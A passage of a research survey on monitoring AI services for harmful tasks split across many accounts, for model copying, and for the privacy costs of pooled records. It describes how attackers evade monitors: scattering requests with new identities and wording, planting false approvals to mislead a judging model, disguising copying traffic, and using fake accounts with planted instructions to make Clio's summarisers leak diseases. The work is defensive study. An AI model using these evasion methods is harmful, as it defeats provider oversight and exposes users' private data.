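| 10 times | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 times | Clustering | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 times | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 times | Clustering | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 times, looser settings | Standard | about 85% | 9.01% |
| 100 times, looser settings | Clustering | 85.0% | 4.30% |

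With 100 times as much harmless traffic, pooling raised the detection rate by about 11 percentage points at the same false-alarm rate. The standard monitor can reach 55% without combining information across accounts because each campaign gives it many chances to raise a flag. If a campaign has 20 conversations and the monitor independently flags each with a probability of 4%, it flags at least one conversation in 56% of campaigns. Pooling improves on this by combining several weak signals.

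Pooling also shortened the attacks. At the looser settings, the 99th percentile of steps before detection was 25.4, compared with 37.2 for a standard monitor that caught 68.3% of campaigns. Early detection matters because a refusal at the last step may come after the attacker has most of what they need.

The false alarms are considerable. In one simulated stream of 272 harmful and 27,200 harmless conversations, a rate of 1.47% means refusals in about 400 harmless conversations. The advantage of pooling also shrinks as harmless traffic grows, and a large public service is likely to have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. Brown and colleagues suggest filtering the traffic first, so that the monitor searches only a part where attacks make up a larger share.

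### Two months of attacks on the monitor

Six people then attacked successive versions of the monitor for two months. They could see its internal workings, including each request's suspicion score and cluster. They made over 100,000 attempts in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user IDs.

Brown and colleagues found that changes in names and vocabulary could scatter related requests among neighbouring clusters and delay a review, so the final version considers a set of related clusters for each request instead of only the nearest. They also found that ambiguous conversations stayed in a cluster's memory too long, which harmed honest users by making the monitor treat later, harmless conversations as suspicious. They responded by removing duplicates and giving the judging model only the most suspicious entries.

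In the exercise, the monitor unexpectedly helped against attackers who tried to talk the model out of its safety rules without splitting a task. These attackers reused variants of the same text under different user IDs, and the monitor flagged them more often as related activity accumulated in other sessions. The length of the current conversation mattered only at the beginning. The monitor also caught all 29 sessions in which an attacker divided a task within one conversation, and 528 of 644 in which an attacker planted false approvals to mislead the judging model.

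The researchers used the exercise to improve the design, so these rates partly reflect attacks they had already seen. They also say that the monitor does not solve the problem, because an attacker who works hard enough at disguising the pieces can still get some past it.

### Grouping requests by purpose

Clustering by content can miss a split task when its pieces have little content in common. A login page and a mailing program can be parts of the same fraud, but an ordinary embedding may place them far apart. *Divide, Consult, Conquer*, a 2026 paper on split tasks, recommends that monitors track how answers depend on one another, because similar wording is a poor guide.

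In *TwinGate*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) try to learn these connections from examples. They assume that the service has no usable information about who sent a request, so the monitor receives one anonymous stream of text. They trained an encoder, a model that produces embeddings, to give pieces of the same harmful goal similar embeddings even when their subjects differ. Because this training can go too far and group everyone who asks about related subjects, a second encoder, which the training leaves unchanged, checks each match before a request is treated as suspicious because of an earlier one. Each encoder processes a request once, and both can run while the main model is still processing it, so users notice almost no delay.

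The researchers built a collection of 3.62 million requests, including pieces of 8,681 harmful goals and 250,625 harmless ones. They reserved a tenth of the goals for testing, and TwinGate detected over 76% of the harmful ones, with a false-positive rate below 0.2%. Simulated attackers who adapted to TwinGate succeeded 18% of the time.

This false-alarm rate is much lower than the clustering monitor's, but the two tests used different traffic and attacks, and the clustering monitor's rate counts whole conversations. TwinGate's harmless requests came from general collections of instructions and chats. Few of those users would have asked for exactly the things an attacker needed, and users who do are the hardest to tell from an attacker.

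### When the same log fits two situations

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, a later study led by *TwinGate*'s first author, Bowen Sun, examines this harder case. It assumes that the defender has everything a request log can provide, including the text and order of all requests, and knows exactly which ones the service can link. The defender also has unlimited computing power and may know precisely what function each answer performs, but cannot see what recipients do with their answers.

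The three accounts that asked for a login page, a reset e-mail and a mailing program could all be controlled by one criminal who combines the answers, or they could belong to a designer, a bank employee and a newsletter editor who have never met. The texts, times and account details can be identical in both cases, so any rule for allowing or refusing requests must make the same decisions in both. A rule that allows all three requests lets the criminal succeed in the first case, and a rule that refuses any of them turns away an honest user in the second.

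More analysis of the same log cannot remove this ambiguity. Embeddings, suspicion scores, summaries and the model's own answers all come from the requests, so they are the same in both situations. Telling the two apart requires information from outside the log, such as verified identities or records of how someone used an answer.

Certainty is impossible under this argument, but evidence in a log can still make one explanation more likely. For example, three new accounts that appear in the same minute and mention the same bank are probably connected. A clustering monitor relies on such traces, so Sun and colleagues also calculate what the defender can achieve when the attacker leaves none.

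### The price of stopping every task

The calculation assumes that, to the defender, every request for a function is equally likely to be the attacker's. To be certain of stopping the attacker, the defender must then pick one function that the task requires and refuse everyone who asks for it. Picking the function with the fewest honest users keeps wrongful refusals to a minimum. If 50 honest users want a login page, 200 want a reset e-mail and 20 want a mailing program, the defender can stop the fraud by refusing all requests for the mailing program, which turns away 20 honest users.

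Let d be this lowest number for a single task, and let D be the sum of d over all the tasks the defender wants to prevent. Let B be the average number of honest requests for these functions that the defender is willing to refuse. The lowest attack success the defender can guarantee is

attack success = max(0, 1 − B/D),

where attack success is the chance that the attacker completes the least protected task. The formula applies when the attacker has one attempt at each function, cannot get it elsewhere, and no two tasks share a function.

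Since the defender cannot tell the attacker's request from the honest ones, refusing it with probability r means refusing each honest request with probability r too. Preventing one task with probability r therefore means wrongly refusing at least r·d honest requests on average, and preventing all the tasks with that probability means wrongly refusing at least r·D. If the defender's budget is B wrongful refusals, r cannot exceed B/D. The defender can reach this limit by making one random choice for the whole campaign. With probability B/D, it refuses all requests for the function with the fewest honest requests in each task, and otherwise it refuses nothing. In the fraud example, a budget of 5 wrongful refusals out of D = 20 leaves the attacker a 75% chance of success.

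Sun and colleagues applied the formula to 91 artificial programming tasks with harmful aims, which together require 365 functions, or "operations". Commercial models refused the complete tasks but answered separate requests for the operations. In the simplest case, each operation has one honest request. Every task then has d = 1, so D = 91, and stopping all the tasks means refusing 91 of the 365 honest requests, or 24.93%.

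They also generated 11,393 harmless requests for the same operations in other contexts, and ran tests to confirm that the answers did the same job. Each operation had 10 to 53 of these requests. Adding up the lowest count for each of the 91 tasks gives D = 1,998, or 17.54% of the harmless requests. The table applies the formula to both cases.

| Honest requests for the same operations refused | Attack success, 365 honest requests | Attack success, 11,393 honest requests |
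|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96.0% | 94.3% |
| 5% | 79.9% | 71.5% |
| 10% | 59.9% | 43.0% |
| 17.54% | 29.6% | 0% |
| 24.93% | 0% | 0% |

If all the honest traffic grew tenfold, B and D would too, so these percentages would stay the same. A larger service therefore has no advantage here and turns away more people.

### Perfect knowledge of what each request is for

A better language model would identify more accurately what each request contributes to a task. Sun and colleagues tested how much this could help by giving a monitor the exact operation behind each request. The monitor records the operations it has answered in a ledger and refuses any request that would complete a forbidden task. The only remaining choice is whose answers to count together.

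| One ledger for | Attack success | Honest requests for the same operations refused |
|---|---|---|
| Each group of requests that the service can link, with a fresh identity for every attack request | 100% | 0% |
| All users together | 0% | 22.34% |
| Each party that actually combines the answers | 0% | 0% |

The separate ledgers fail for the same reason as per-account limits: every new identity starts with no history. The global ledger stops every attack because it treats all users as if they shared their answers. If strangers have already received a login page and a reset e-mail, the service refuses the next person who wants a mailing program. On a separate set of tasks, a service using the global ledger refused 25.49% of the matching honest requests. The last row is a reference point that no service can match in practice, since it requires knowing who shares answers with whom.

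The global ledger refuses more honest requests than the formula's minimum because it has to accept or refuse each request as it arrives. It refuses whichever piece comes last, even if many honest people need that piece. A defender who could see the whole day's traffic could have refused the rarest pieces instead, which would have blocked 17.12% of the same honest requests rather than 22.35%.

An attacker can deliberately deplete a global ledger, just as they can a shared privacy budget. Someone could request the login page and the reset e-mail only to make the service refuse mailing programs to everyone else. A monitor that escalates to a language model is less vulnerable, because a suspicious cluster leads to a review rather than an automatic refusal. But accidental ambiguous entries raised false alarms in the red-team exercise, and an attacker could plant similar ones deliberately. Letting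 old entries expire would limit the damage but would miss an attacker who spreads the task over a longer period.

### A direct comparison

Sun and colleagues also ran adapted versions of existing monitors on the same tasks. They used separate tasks to choose each monitor's threshold so that it would refuse at most 1% of honest requests for the same operations and at most 0.5% of unrelated requests.

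The clustering monitor and TwinGate blocked nothing at the thresholds selected in this way, so the attacker always succeeded. In the main test, the best monitor that stayed within both limits kept a running summary of related requests and reduced attack success only to 97.64%. Other monitors had some effect but exceeded a limit. When Sun and colleagues tried many thresholds on tasks new to the monitors, a monitor was typically only about 3% more likely to refuse an attacker's request than an honest one for the same operation.

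The comparison put both designs at a disadvantage. Every monitor with a language model as its judge used a small model with two billion parameters, while Brown and colleagues had used GPT-4.1 mini. The judges also received only the first 400 characters of each request, and in nearly all the harmless requests those characters contained background text before the question. TwinGate's input was even shorter and covered less than 5% of a typical request. After the researchers corrected this, TwinGate recognised relevant requests better but still blocked nothing within the limits. Thresholds that met only the 1% limit made it refuse 43–63% of unrelated traffic.

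These results are therefore weak evidence of how well a carefully built clustering monitor would work. The experiment with perfect knowledge is stronger evidence, because a better judge or a longer input could not improve on its result without information about who shares the answers.

### Why the two studies reach different conclusions

Brown and colleagues report a useful monitor, while Sun and colleagues report finding none. Much of the disagreement comes from the different harmless traffic they used. Brown and colleagues used ordinary coding and browsing conversations, in which few people would be doing the same work as the attacker, so a cluster full of suspicious security work stands out. Sun and colleagues surrounded every piece of an attack with at least ten harmless requests for the same operation, so the attacker's cluster looks like everyone else's.

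The two studies also measure success differently. Brown and colleagues count a campaign as caught once one request is refused, even if the attacker finishes the task without that answer. This makes sense if a detection leads to an investigation and closed accounts. Sun and colleagues count an attack as successful if the attacker obtains every necessary answer, even if the defender raised an alarm. Brown and colleagues report results at false-alarm rates of 1.47% of harmless conversations and above, while Sun and colleagues allow up to 0.5% of unrelated requests to be refused. A conversation can contain many requests, so the rates are not directly comparable, but the second limit may well exclude settings that the first study counts as successes.

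The two studies differ most in their attackers. In the first, the pieces of an attack come from one project and carry traces of it, such as subject matter or phrasing. Sun and colleagues deliberately remove these traces by assigning the attacker's role in turn to different requests for an operation while keeping everything visible the same, so nothing in the text identifies the attacker. This represents an attacker who writes exactly like the honest users and never reuses an identity.

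Real attackers probably fall between the two. The people who attacked the clustering monitor knew how it worked and still reused their own material across accounts, and accounts in the model-copying campaigns that Anthropic reported shared templates and payment details. Pooling by topic is worth having against such actors. *Divide, Consult, Conquer* argues similarly that even a monitor that cannot observe everything forces the attacker to use more identities, coordinate them elsewhere, and ask less with each. Providers should not assume that pooling will stop a careful actor. A published detection rate also means little unless the reader knows how many accounts the test attacker used and how many honest users wanted the same things.

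### Lowering the cost to honest users

The formula suggests that a topic ledger is practical when a task depends on a function that few honest users need, because a provider can restrict that function and leave the common ones alone. Refusing requests for login pages would anger thousands of web designers, but some dangerous projects need a step that hardly anyone else performs. Preventing several tasks together also requires refusing fewer honest requests when the tasks share a function. When Sun and colleagues let 80% of the operations serve more than one task, the share of matching honest requests refused to stop all 91 tasks fell from 17.54% to 13.41%.

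The total number of refusals depends on the share of harmless requests that ask for a sensitive function. If that share is 0.061%, refusing a quarter of those requests adds up to about 16 refusals per 100,000 harmless requests. If it is 4.99%, the same policy refuses about 1,270. Even when the total is low, the refusals fall on people whose ordinary work resembles the forbidden task, such as security researchers. They lose a quarter of their requests for those functions, however large the rest of the service is.

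Recognising honest users is more promising than refusing fewer of them at random. Sun and colleagues compared two extreme patterns of honest use. If all honest requests came from new identities, stopping every attack meant refusing 17.54% of the matching requests. If honest users of a function kept returning under a recognisable identity and the attacker always arrived under a new one, the defender could refuse only newcomers, which reduced the share refused to 0.80%. Between these extremes, the outcome depended heavily on how the honest requests were grouped. With wrongful refusals limited to 1%, the median attack success rate across many simulated groupings was about 80%, and the rate was between 36% and 91% in nine out of ten groupings.

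Repeated attempts worsen this trade-off for the defender. Also, refusing newcomers does little harm only while new identities are a sign of attack, which stops being true if the attacker lets accounts age before using them or rents established ones. A provider can make this sign more reliable by requiring verification before an account may use the rarest functions.

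## Pooling traffic to detect model copying spread over many accounts

A company that copies a language model may never ask it for anything dangerous. It can send school maths problems or coding exercises, and the harm comes from training another model on the answers. A monitor that looks for pieces of a forbidden task would find nothing in these requests. But a copier usually wants many answers on particular subjects, so its traffic can differ from ordinary customers' even when every request looks harmless.

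### Judging one account at a time

The first detectors looked for this difference within a single account. They protected image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories. *PRADA* (2018) compares each new picture with earlier ones from the same client that the classifier put in the same category, and measures its distance from the most similar one. For ordinary pictures, these distances roughly follow a bell curve. Copying attacks at the time made many of their pictures by altering earlier ones in a controlled way, so the distances bunched around a few values. Once PRADA has more than 100 distances for a client, it raises an alarm if they fit a bell curve too poorly. On a classifier of handwritten digits, it flagged two attacks after 120 to 140 pictures and a slower one after 5,560, with no false alarms. SEAT, a detector from 2021, instead counts pairs of similar pictures within each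 account.

Dividing the queries weakens both tests. Suppose a copier spreads 1,640 queries a week evenly over 50 accounts. Each account sends about 33, so PRADA would not start testing any of them until the fourth week. The 1,640 queries form about 1.3 million pairs, but only 2% of those pairs fall within one account, and SEAT cannot compare the rest. PRADA's designers acknowledged that an attacker with enough clients could get around it. SEAT's designers found that attackers who adapted to it needed 3.8 to 16 times as many accounts, which is a small expense at a dollar per account.

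Neither PRADA nor SEAT in its original form works well on text. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, applied both to queries for language models and found that they separated copiers from harmless users about as well as chance. PRADA flagged 49.0% of the copiers' query streams and 51.6% of the harmless ones, while SEAT flagged 15.0% of copiers and 14.3% of harmless users.

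*FDINet* (2023), another detector for image classifiers, went beyond single accounts by testing pairs of clients for collusion. A large service has too many pairs to check, so later work pools the traffic first.

### Comparing a window of traffic with ordinary traffic

The detector that Liu and colleagues published in June 2026 ignores which account sent each query. It collects a window of 1,500 queries from any number of accounts, turns each query into an embedding, and compares the window with batches of past queries that the provider believes to be harmless.

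The comparison uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how much two collections differ. Let k(x, y) be the similarity of two embeddings, close to 1 if they are nearly identical and close to 0 if they are far apart. If x and x′ are different queries from the window, and y and y′ are different queries from a harmless batch, then

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 · average k(x, y).

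If the window and the harmless batch come from the same mix of queries, the three averages are about equal and the result is near zero. The result rises when the window contains many queries on one subject, because those queries resemble one another more than they resemble the harmless batch.

Mixing in harmless traffic reduces the score quickly. If copying queries make up a share s of the window, MMD² is s² times what it would be for copying queries alone. Suppose the average similarity is 0.6 between two copying queries, 0.2 between two harmless ones, and 0.1 between one of each. A window of pure copying then scores 0.6 + 0.2 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.6. The score falls to 0.006 when copying queries make up 10% of the window, and to 0.0015 when they make up 5%.

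To set the threshold, the detector compares harmless batches with one another 1,000 times and takes the score that only 5% of these comparisons exceed. It then compares each new window with 20 harmless batches and averages the scores. Averaging reduces chance variation, so far fewer than 5% of harmless windows raise an alarm.

Liu and colleagues tested the detector on fourteen combinations of copying and harmless queries, using four published copying methods. They also adapted the older detectors to judge whole windows. The last four columns show how many windows each detector flagged when copying queries made up the given share.

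| Detector | Harmless windows flagged | 5% copying | 10% copying | 25% copying | 100% copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% |
| SEAT, adapted | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 93.2% | 100% |
| PRADA, adapted | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 77.8% |

The MMD detector catches copying far more often in larger windows. On five of the combinations, it flagged 74.4% of windows with 5% copying when each window held 1,500 queries, but only 1.2% when each held 100. The score falls with the square of the copying share, and its random noise is inversely proportional to the window size, so detecting half the share equally well takes a window about four times as large. By this estimate, a share of 0.5% would need about 150,000 queries to stand out as clearly as 5% does among 1,500.

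That calculation assumes ordinary traffic stays the same. It did in the experiment, because Liu and colleagues drew their harmless windows from the same collections as the reference batches. Most of the collections were also narrow, such as film reviews or news items. On a real service, the mix of subjects changes from week to week, and a larger window makes the test more sensitive to these changes as well as to copying. When Khilar ran the MMD test on recorded weeks of chatbot traffic, with a threshold meant to give 1% false alarms, it flagged 11.6% of the harmless windows.

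An alarm about a window also doesn't tell the provider which accounts caused it.

### Finding accounts that deviate in the same direction

Khilar's monitor, published in October 2026, is designed to pick out a group of accounts that payment details and network addresses have failed to link. It therefore uses only the queries, the account that sent each one, and the history of earlier weeks.

1. **Make a fingerprint for each account.** The monitor embeds every query and applies 300 random probes. Each probe works like a wave running through the space of embeddings. Queries at the same height of the wave reinforce one another, and queries spread along it cancel out. Together, the 300 totals describe which subjects the account keeps returning to.
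2. **Compare it with recent weeks.** If an account sends n queries and a probe gives the total ρ, the monitor calculates y = (ρ − nμ) / (σ√n), where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for one query over the previous four weeks. This means that asking about a popular subject doesn't make an account look unusual. (The full version also corrects for overlap between probes.)
3. **Look for a shared direction.** The monitor subtracts the week's average deviation, then compares the direction of every account's deviations with every other account's. It finds the strongest common pattern and selects the fewest accounts that carry half of its weight.
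4. **Score the group.** It measures how concentrated the group's queries are on a broad scale and on a fine one, and takes the logarithm of the ratio. Accounts that ask about one subject in many different ways score high. Accounts that send nearly identical messages score low because they are concentrated on both scales.
5. **Compare with past weeks.** The monitor raises an alarm if the score exceeds 99% of the scores it calculated in the same way for earlier weeks.

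The third step addresses a weakness in Khilar's first version, which gave more weight to accounts with larger deviations. Suppose that two probes give a deviation of (6, 2) for an account that sends only maths problems. A second account that sends half maths problems and half ordinary requests might have a smaller deviation of (3, 1), but in the same direction. A chemistry student's account at (0, 9) has the largest deviation of the three and points in a different direction. The first version tended to select accounts like the student's, whereas the later one matches the two maths accounts perfectly.

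The last step, setting the alarm threshold, requires whole past weeks of traffic. Shuffling accounts from different weeks is a common shortcut for estimating how high the score gets by chance, but it separates classmates, colleagues and others who were asking about the same thing at the same time. The resulting threshold is too low, so the monitor raises an alarm whenever such a group appears. Thresholds also go out of date. Those that Khilar set once on early weeks flagged 12% of later harmless windows instead of the intended 1%.

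### How ordinary groups limit detection

Benign coordination is similar behaviour among unrelated or legitimately related users. Hundreds of students ask about the same problems before a homework deadline, and a company's scripts may send the same kind of request from several accounts. A monitor that looks for unusually coordinated accounts will find such a group every week. It can detect a campaign only if the campaign stands out more than nearly all of these groups do.

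The limit is easiest to calculate when an ordinary group behaves exactly like the campaign. Suppose that such a group appears in a share π of ordinary weeks, and that the provider accepts alarms in at most a share α of them. As with identical requests in a split task, the monitor must flag both with the same probability. If that probability is r, the group alone causes alarms in π·r of ordinary weeks, which gives

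r ≤ α/π.

If the false-alarm rate is α = 1% and legitimate traffic contains a group similar to the campaign in one week out of five, no test can catch the campaign more than 5% of the time. A larger window doesn't raise this limit.

Even a few groups of ordinary accounts can hide a copying campaign from a monitor. Khilar simulated 100 accounts querying an image classifier, 20 of which were copying it. A monitor detected the campaign in every window when the ordinary accounts acted independently, but in none when each window contained one tight cluster of ten ordinary accounts, because the cluster was more concentrated than the campaign.

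A provider can measure benign coordination in its own records without having seen an attack. It calculates the strength of the strongest common pattern in a real week, then repeats the calculation after shuffling that week's queries among the accounts. In the weeks that Khilar used for development, the real pattern was 1.14 times as strong as the shuffled one, barely more than chance would produce. In later weeks of the same log, the ratio was 2.22. A monitor that performs well at first may therefore later have to detect attacks amid much stronger benign coordination.

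### A test on 17 later weeks

Khilar developed the monitor on about a million user messages to ChatGPT, treating each IP address as an account. To check for overfitting, Khilar then fixed the design and ran it once on data from 17 later weeks, from May to September 2024. Each test window contained 64 to 252 accounts from a single week, and in the campaign tests 50 copying accounts replaced ordinary ones. A campaign counted as caught only if the monitor raised an alarm on the window with the copying accounts but not on the same window without them.

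The table compares three versions of the monitor. The third examines up to 20 groups in each window and keeps the highest score. Each rate is a share of windows.

| Traffic added to the window | Selecting by size | Selecting by direction | Up to 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Copying with a set of maths problems | 86% | 100% | 97% |
| The same, half diluted with ordinary requests | 0% | 57% | 0% |
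| Copying designed to resemble ordinary traffic | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Legitimate maths test from 10 accounts | 87% | 100% | 97% |
| Legitimate maths test from 3 accounts | 88% | 34% | 93% |

All versions caught the undiluted campaign in most windows. Only the version that compares directions caught diluted campaigns at this false-alarm rate, and its detection rate rose to 96% when it received all of a week's accounts instead of a sample. Khilar did not run per-account monitors on these weeks. On the development weeks, a test that scored each account separately caught at most 1% of campaigns, even though it raised false alarms in 5.3% of harmless windows.

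The success rates of 86–100% apply to a single collection of maths problems. On the development weeks, the version that selects by size caught 93% of campaigns using these problems, but only 62% of those using programming exercises and 1% of those using a broad collection of instructions. A broad collection resembles what ordinary users ask, so copying a model's general abilities may be much harder to detect than copying its mathematical ability.

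When the first version raised an alarm, at least 94% of the accounts it flagged belonged to the campaign, but it found only 12–31% of the campaign's accounts. An investigator would have a few good leads but still need payment records or other evidence to find the remaining accounts.

Khilar is an independent researcher and the study's only author. The code is public and includes a list of 184 predictions written before the experiments. Of these predictions, 74 failed. The list makes selective reporting less likely, although no outside party recorded when Khilar made the predictions.

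### The cost of staying hidden

A copier can escape detection by behaving more like an ordinary customer, but ordinary requests may teach its model little. Khilar measured this trade-off by training a small model of 360 million parameters on the questions and answers that each campaign would have collected. Before training, the model solved 14 of 400 school maths problems. An undisguised campaign of 3,000 queries from the maths collection raised its score by 10.4 percentage points, or about 42 problems. A campaign in which half the requests were ordinary raised it by 7.6 points. The most successful campaign that escaped every version of the monitor raised it by 4.4 points, 42% of the gain from the undisguised campaign.

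These figures depend on what the model can already do. A different small model, which could solve about a third of the problems from the start, gained 9.8 points from only 100 maths questions and no more from 900. It was mainly learning how to present its answers. Diluting the questions or choosing more natural-looking ones made no measurable difference to the gain, so the copier could stay hidden without getting a worse model.

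The 42% also comes from one student model, one subject and two training runs. The 4.4-point gain amounts to about 18 problems, and the answers came from existing data sets and logs instead of a live model. Khilar used a small language model to disguise the requests and notes that a leading one might do it far better. Liu and colleagues found a similar loss in a different setting. When they chose queries that their detector was less likely to flag, the copy's accuracy at judging film reviews fell from 76.4% to about 67%.

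There is also a theoretical limit on how much a copier can take from a monitor that already knows which accounts to watch. Let p be the share of ordinary queries that would be useful to the copier, n the number of queries it sends, and α the accepted chance of a false alarm. The copier can add only about

√(2p(1 − p) · n · ln(1/α))

useful queries beyond the p·n that ordinary users would have sent anyway. In Khilar's data p was 1.48%. Over twelve weeks of 1,640 queries, with α = 1%, that means about 51 extra queries on top of 291. Sending four times as many queries only doubles the extra number. Real monitors don't know which accounts to watch, so they allow more.

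By the same reasoning, defenders benefit from observing traffic for longer, because small differences add up over weeks. Khilar did not measure how many weeks the direction-based version would need to catch a well-disguised campaign while raising few false alarms.

Early detection doesn't always prevent the harm. The monitor typically caught the undisguised maths campaign in its first week, but by then the campaign had collected enough answers to raise the small model's score by 8.8 points. Stopping a campaign after a week matters more when the copier needs millions of answers, as the campaigns that Anthropic reported apparently did.

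### Where detection fails

Legitimate testing looks the same as copying. Companies and researchers often send a standard set of questions to a model to see how good it is, and they may use several accounts to finish sooner. In the 17-week test, the direction-based monitor flagged every such run from ten accounts, as often as it flagged copying. In the development weeks, it caught campaigns that used maths questions written by people even more often than campaigns that used machine-generated ones, because it responds to any group of accounts that concentrate on a subject few others ask about, whatever they do with the answers. Tests that covered many subjects set it off only 2–7% of the time. A provider should therefore have a person look into an alarm before restricting anyone.

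A second problem is that a campaign can be a very small share of the accounts on a large service. In Khilar's main tests, the campaign held 14–50% of the accounts in a window. When its share was 2.5% or less, no version gave both reliable detection and few false alarms. The almost 25,000 accounts in Anthropic's June letter would be about 2.5% of a service with a million active accounts, and a campaign with 50 accounts among 100,000 has a share of 0.05%.

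Khilar traced part of this failure to the selection of accounts. As the population grew from 250 to 10,000 accounts, the first version's detection rate fell from 100% to zero, even with a threshold chosen in hindsight. When Khilar gave it the correct 50 accounts, they scored above the threshold every time, but on its own the monitor was selecting ordinary groups. Examining up to 20 groups solved this for undiluted campaigns, detecting 93–100% of them, but again only with a threshold chosen in hindsight. With thresholds that a provider could have set, the lowest false-alarm rate was 5%. Splitting a large service into small windows doesn't help, since each window may then contain only one of the campaign's accounts, and all versions failed in that test.

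Relays may be impossible to detect from queries alone. In the alleged Moonshot campaign, the requests came from real people with ordinary purposes. If a relay's accounts send the same mix of requests as other customers, the limit r ≤ α/π applies with π close to 1, and the monitor catches the relay no more often than it raises false alarms. Staying hidden also takes no extra effort, because the relay's users keep supplying genuine requests. Khilar did not simulate a relay, so this is an argument rather than an experimental result. A real relay might still look unusual if it mixed many people's conversations in one account or forwarded only the most valuable requests.

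Both detectors also depend on a history free of copying queries. When Liu and colleagues put copying queries into 5% of the reference data, the detector flagged 62.7% of harmless windows and only 0.3% of those with 5% copying, because the contaminated windows now matched the reference and the harmless ones did not. In Khilar's test, the direction-based monitor's detection rate fell from 98% to 32% when the campaign had already been growing during the calibration weeks. Keeping an old, trusted reference helps somewhat, but it becomes outdated as users' interests change. In one experiment with the first version, an old reference raised detection of such a campaign from 12% to 44% but also raised the false-alarm rate to 5.2%.

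Finally, nobody has shown how these detectors perform on a provider's own records. Khilar's data come from consumer chats, whereas much copying goes through APIs, and the IP addresses in the data correspond only roughly to accounts. Business customers' traffic may be more coordinated than consumer chats because their programs send similar requests all day. That would make copying harder to detect, but only providers have the logs to test this.

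### Changing the answers

Some defences make answers less useful for training instead of trying to detect copying. Khilar describes a method that derives the randomness in each answer from a secret seed, so collecting answers through many accounts produces a worse copy. Other methods steer copiers toward knowledge of little value, or plant a hidden behaviour that later reveals the copy. These approaches can work without linking accounts, so they are attractive against campaigns that monitoring cannot detect.

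Defenses that distort answers can reduce quality for honest customers. Liu and colleagues cite results for CAP, a method that distorts answers more as an account's queries cover more ground. It reduced the accuracy of copies from 86–94% to 51–53%, while legitimate users still got 79–88% accuracy. If the provider measures coverage separately for each account, a copier can reduce the distortion by splitting queries among more accounts.

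## Protecting the privacy of users whose requests are pooled

A per-account limit needs almost no personal information, because the service keeps one number for each account and can delete each request after answering it. A service that pools requests has to store much more, and nearly all of it concerns people who have done nothing wrong.

### What a shared record contains

| What the service keeps | What it is for | What it can reveal | How long it stays useful |
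|---|---|---|---|
| Request text | Letting a reviewer judge whether pieces fit together | Anything the user wrote, including names and illnesses | Until someone has reviewed it |
| Embeddings | Comparing new requests with old ones | The subject, and sometimes the wording | As long as a split task might take |
| Topic labels | Counting requests by topic | A person's interests, if the label stays attached to an account | One counting period |
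| Suspicion scores | Combining weak signals | That a program once rated someone as dangerous | As long as the requests behind them |
| Links between accounts | Sharing one allowance | That people share a card, an employer or a home | As long as the accounts exist |

Few services need all of these. The clustering monitor designed by Brown and colleagues needs text, embeddings and scores, while a simple cap on one topic needs only labels and a count. Embeddings are not anonymous, because anyone with the same embedding model can embed a guess at the text and see how closely the result matches the stored one.

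Records of pooled requests can harm users in three ways. Other users may infer something about them from how the service responds, the provider's staff may read or misuse the records, and the service may treat someone as a suspect because of a lawful interest. A safeguard against one of these harms may not protect against the others.

### How a shared counter reveals someone else's request

Suppose a gardening club's assistant answers at most ten questions a day about orchids across all members. Ben normally gets ten answers before the assistant refuses. Today it refuses after nine, so another member must have asked one question. If Ben knows that Ann is the only other member who grows orchids, he knows that she asked it. A shared counter could also reveal that someone asked about a disease or a divorce. Limiting Ben's account gives Ann little protection, since he could send each question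 from a different account.

*Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) calls this kind of leak a side channel because it comes from a component around the model, not from the model itself. The researchers tested a filter that protects image classifiers. Attackers try to fool a classifier by sending many slight variants of one picture, so the filter stores a fingerprint of every picture from every user and refuses close matches. The researchers submitted 1,000 small photographs as ordinary users, then sent the same photographs and 1,000 new ones as an attacker. The filter refused every photograph that a user had already submitted and none of the others, so the attacker could tell the two sets apart without error.

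The attacker needs the picture, or a close copy, to ask about it, so the leak confirms guesses but does not expose unknown pictures. Guessing is easiest when there are few possibilities, as with a standard form in which only the name changes.

A threshold above one makes the inference less certain. In another experiment, Debenedetti and colleagues studied a filter that removes groups of 11 or more similar pictures from training data. The attacker contributed ten copies of a target picture and checked whether the group reached 11. The target was certainly absent if the group stayed below 11, but it was present only 70% of the time when the group reached 11, because other people's similar pictures had sometimes brought it to that size. A topic counter should behave similarly and so protect people better on busy topics than on rare ones.

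Debenedetti and colleagues argued that detectors of model copying would have the same weakness if they pooled everyone's queries, but did not test this. Khilar, whose monitor does pool queries, acknowledges the risk. The danger is smaller when an alarm only goes to an investigator, because users see no change in the service. A monitor that refuses requests immediately reveals more. In the clustering monitor, about 1% of requests wait for a second model to review them, and a user whose innocent-looking request takes unusually long may infer that related suspicious material is already in the store. This leak is inferred from the design and has not been measured.

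### Summaries in place of conversations

A provider can reduce what its staff see by giving them summaries. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, published the first detailed account of such a system for a major AI assistant, Anthropic's Claude. It works in four steps:

1. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details.
2. The system groups similar summaries and discards groups with too few accounts or conversations.
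3. A second model writes a title and a short description for each remaining group.
4. Another model reads the descriptions and removes any that contain private information.

Analysts see only what is left. In a check of 5,000 conversations, about 10% of the originals contained details that could identify a person or a small organisation. After the first step, about 1.5% still did, and none of the group descriptions did.

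That check measured accidental leaks. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a deliberate attack on a local copy of Clio. They mixed invented medical conversations with 1,000 real ones from a public collection. The attacker knew the target's age, sex and one symptom, and wanted to learn the target's disease. Clio's minimum group size is a privacy protection, but it counts accounts, so an actor with Sybil identities can fill a group with planted conversations until it passes the minimum with only one real person in it. The planted text also contained instructions that misled the summarising models.

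When the copy ran on Claude models, the attack named a disease for 17 of 100 targets and was right every time. Guessing from the known facts alone would have been right for about a quarter of those 17. With Qwen models, the attack gave an answer for 65 targets and was almost always right. In a separate test, the model that performs the final privacy check accepted all 163 descriptions from which the attacker had extracted a disease. For many of its top ratings, the stated reason was that the text contained no names or places, and the model treated age, sex and illness as general information.

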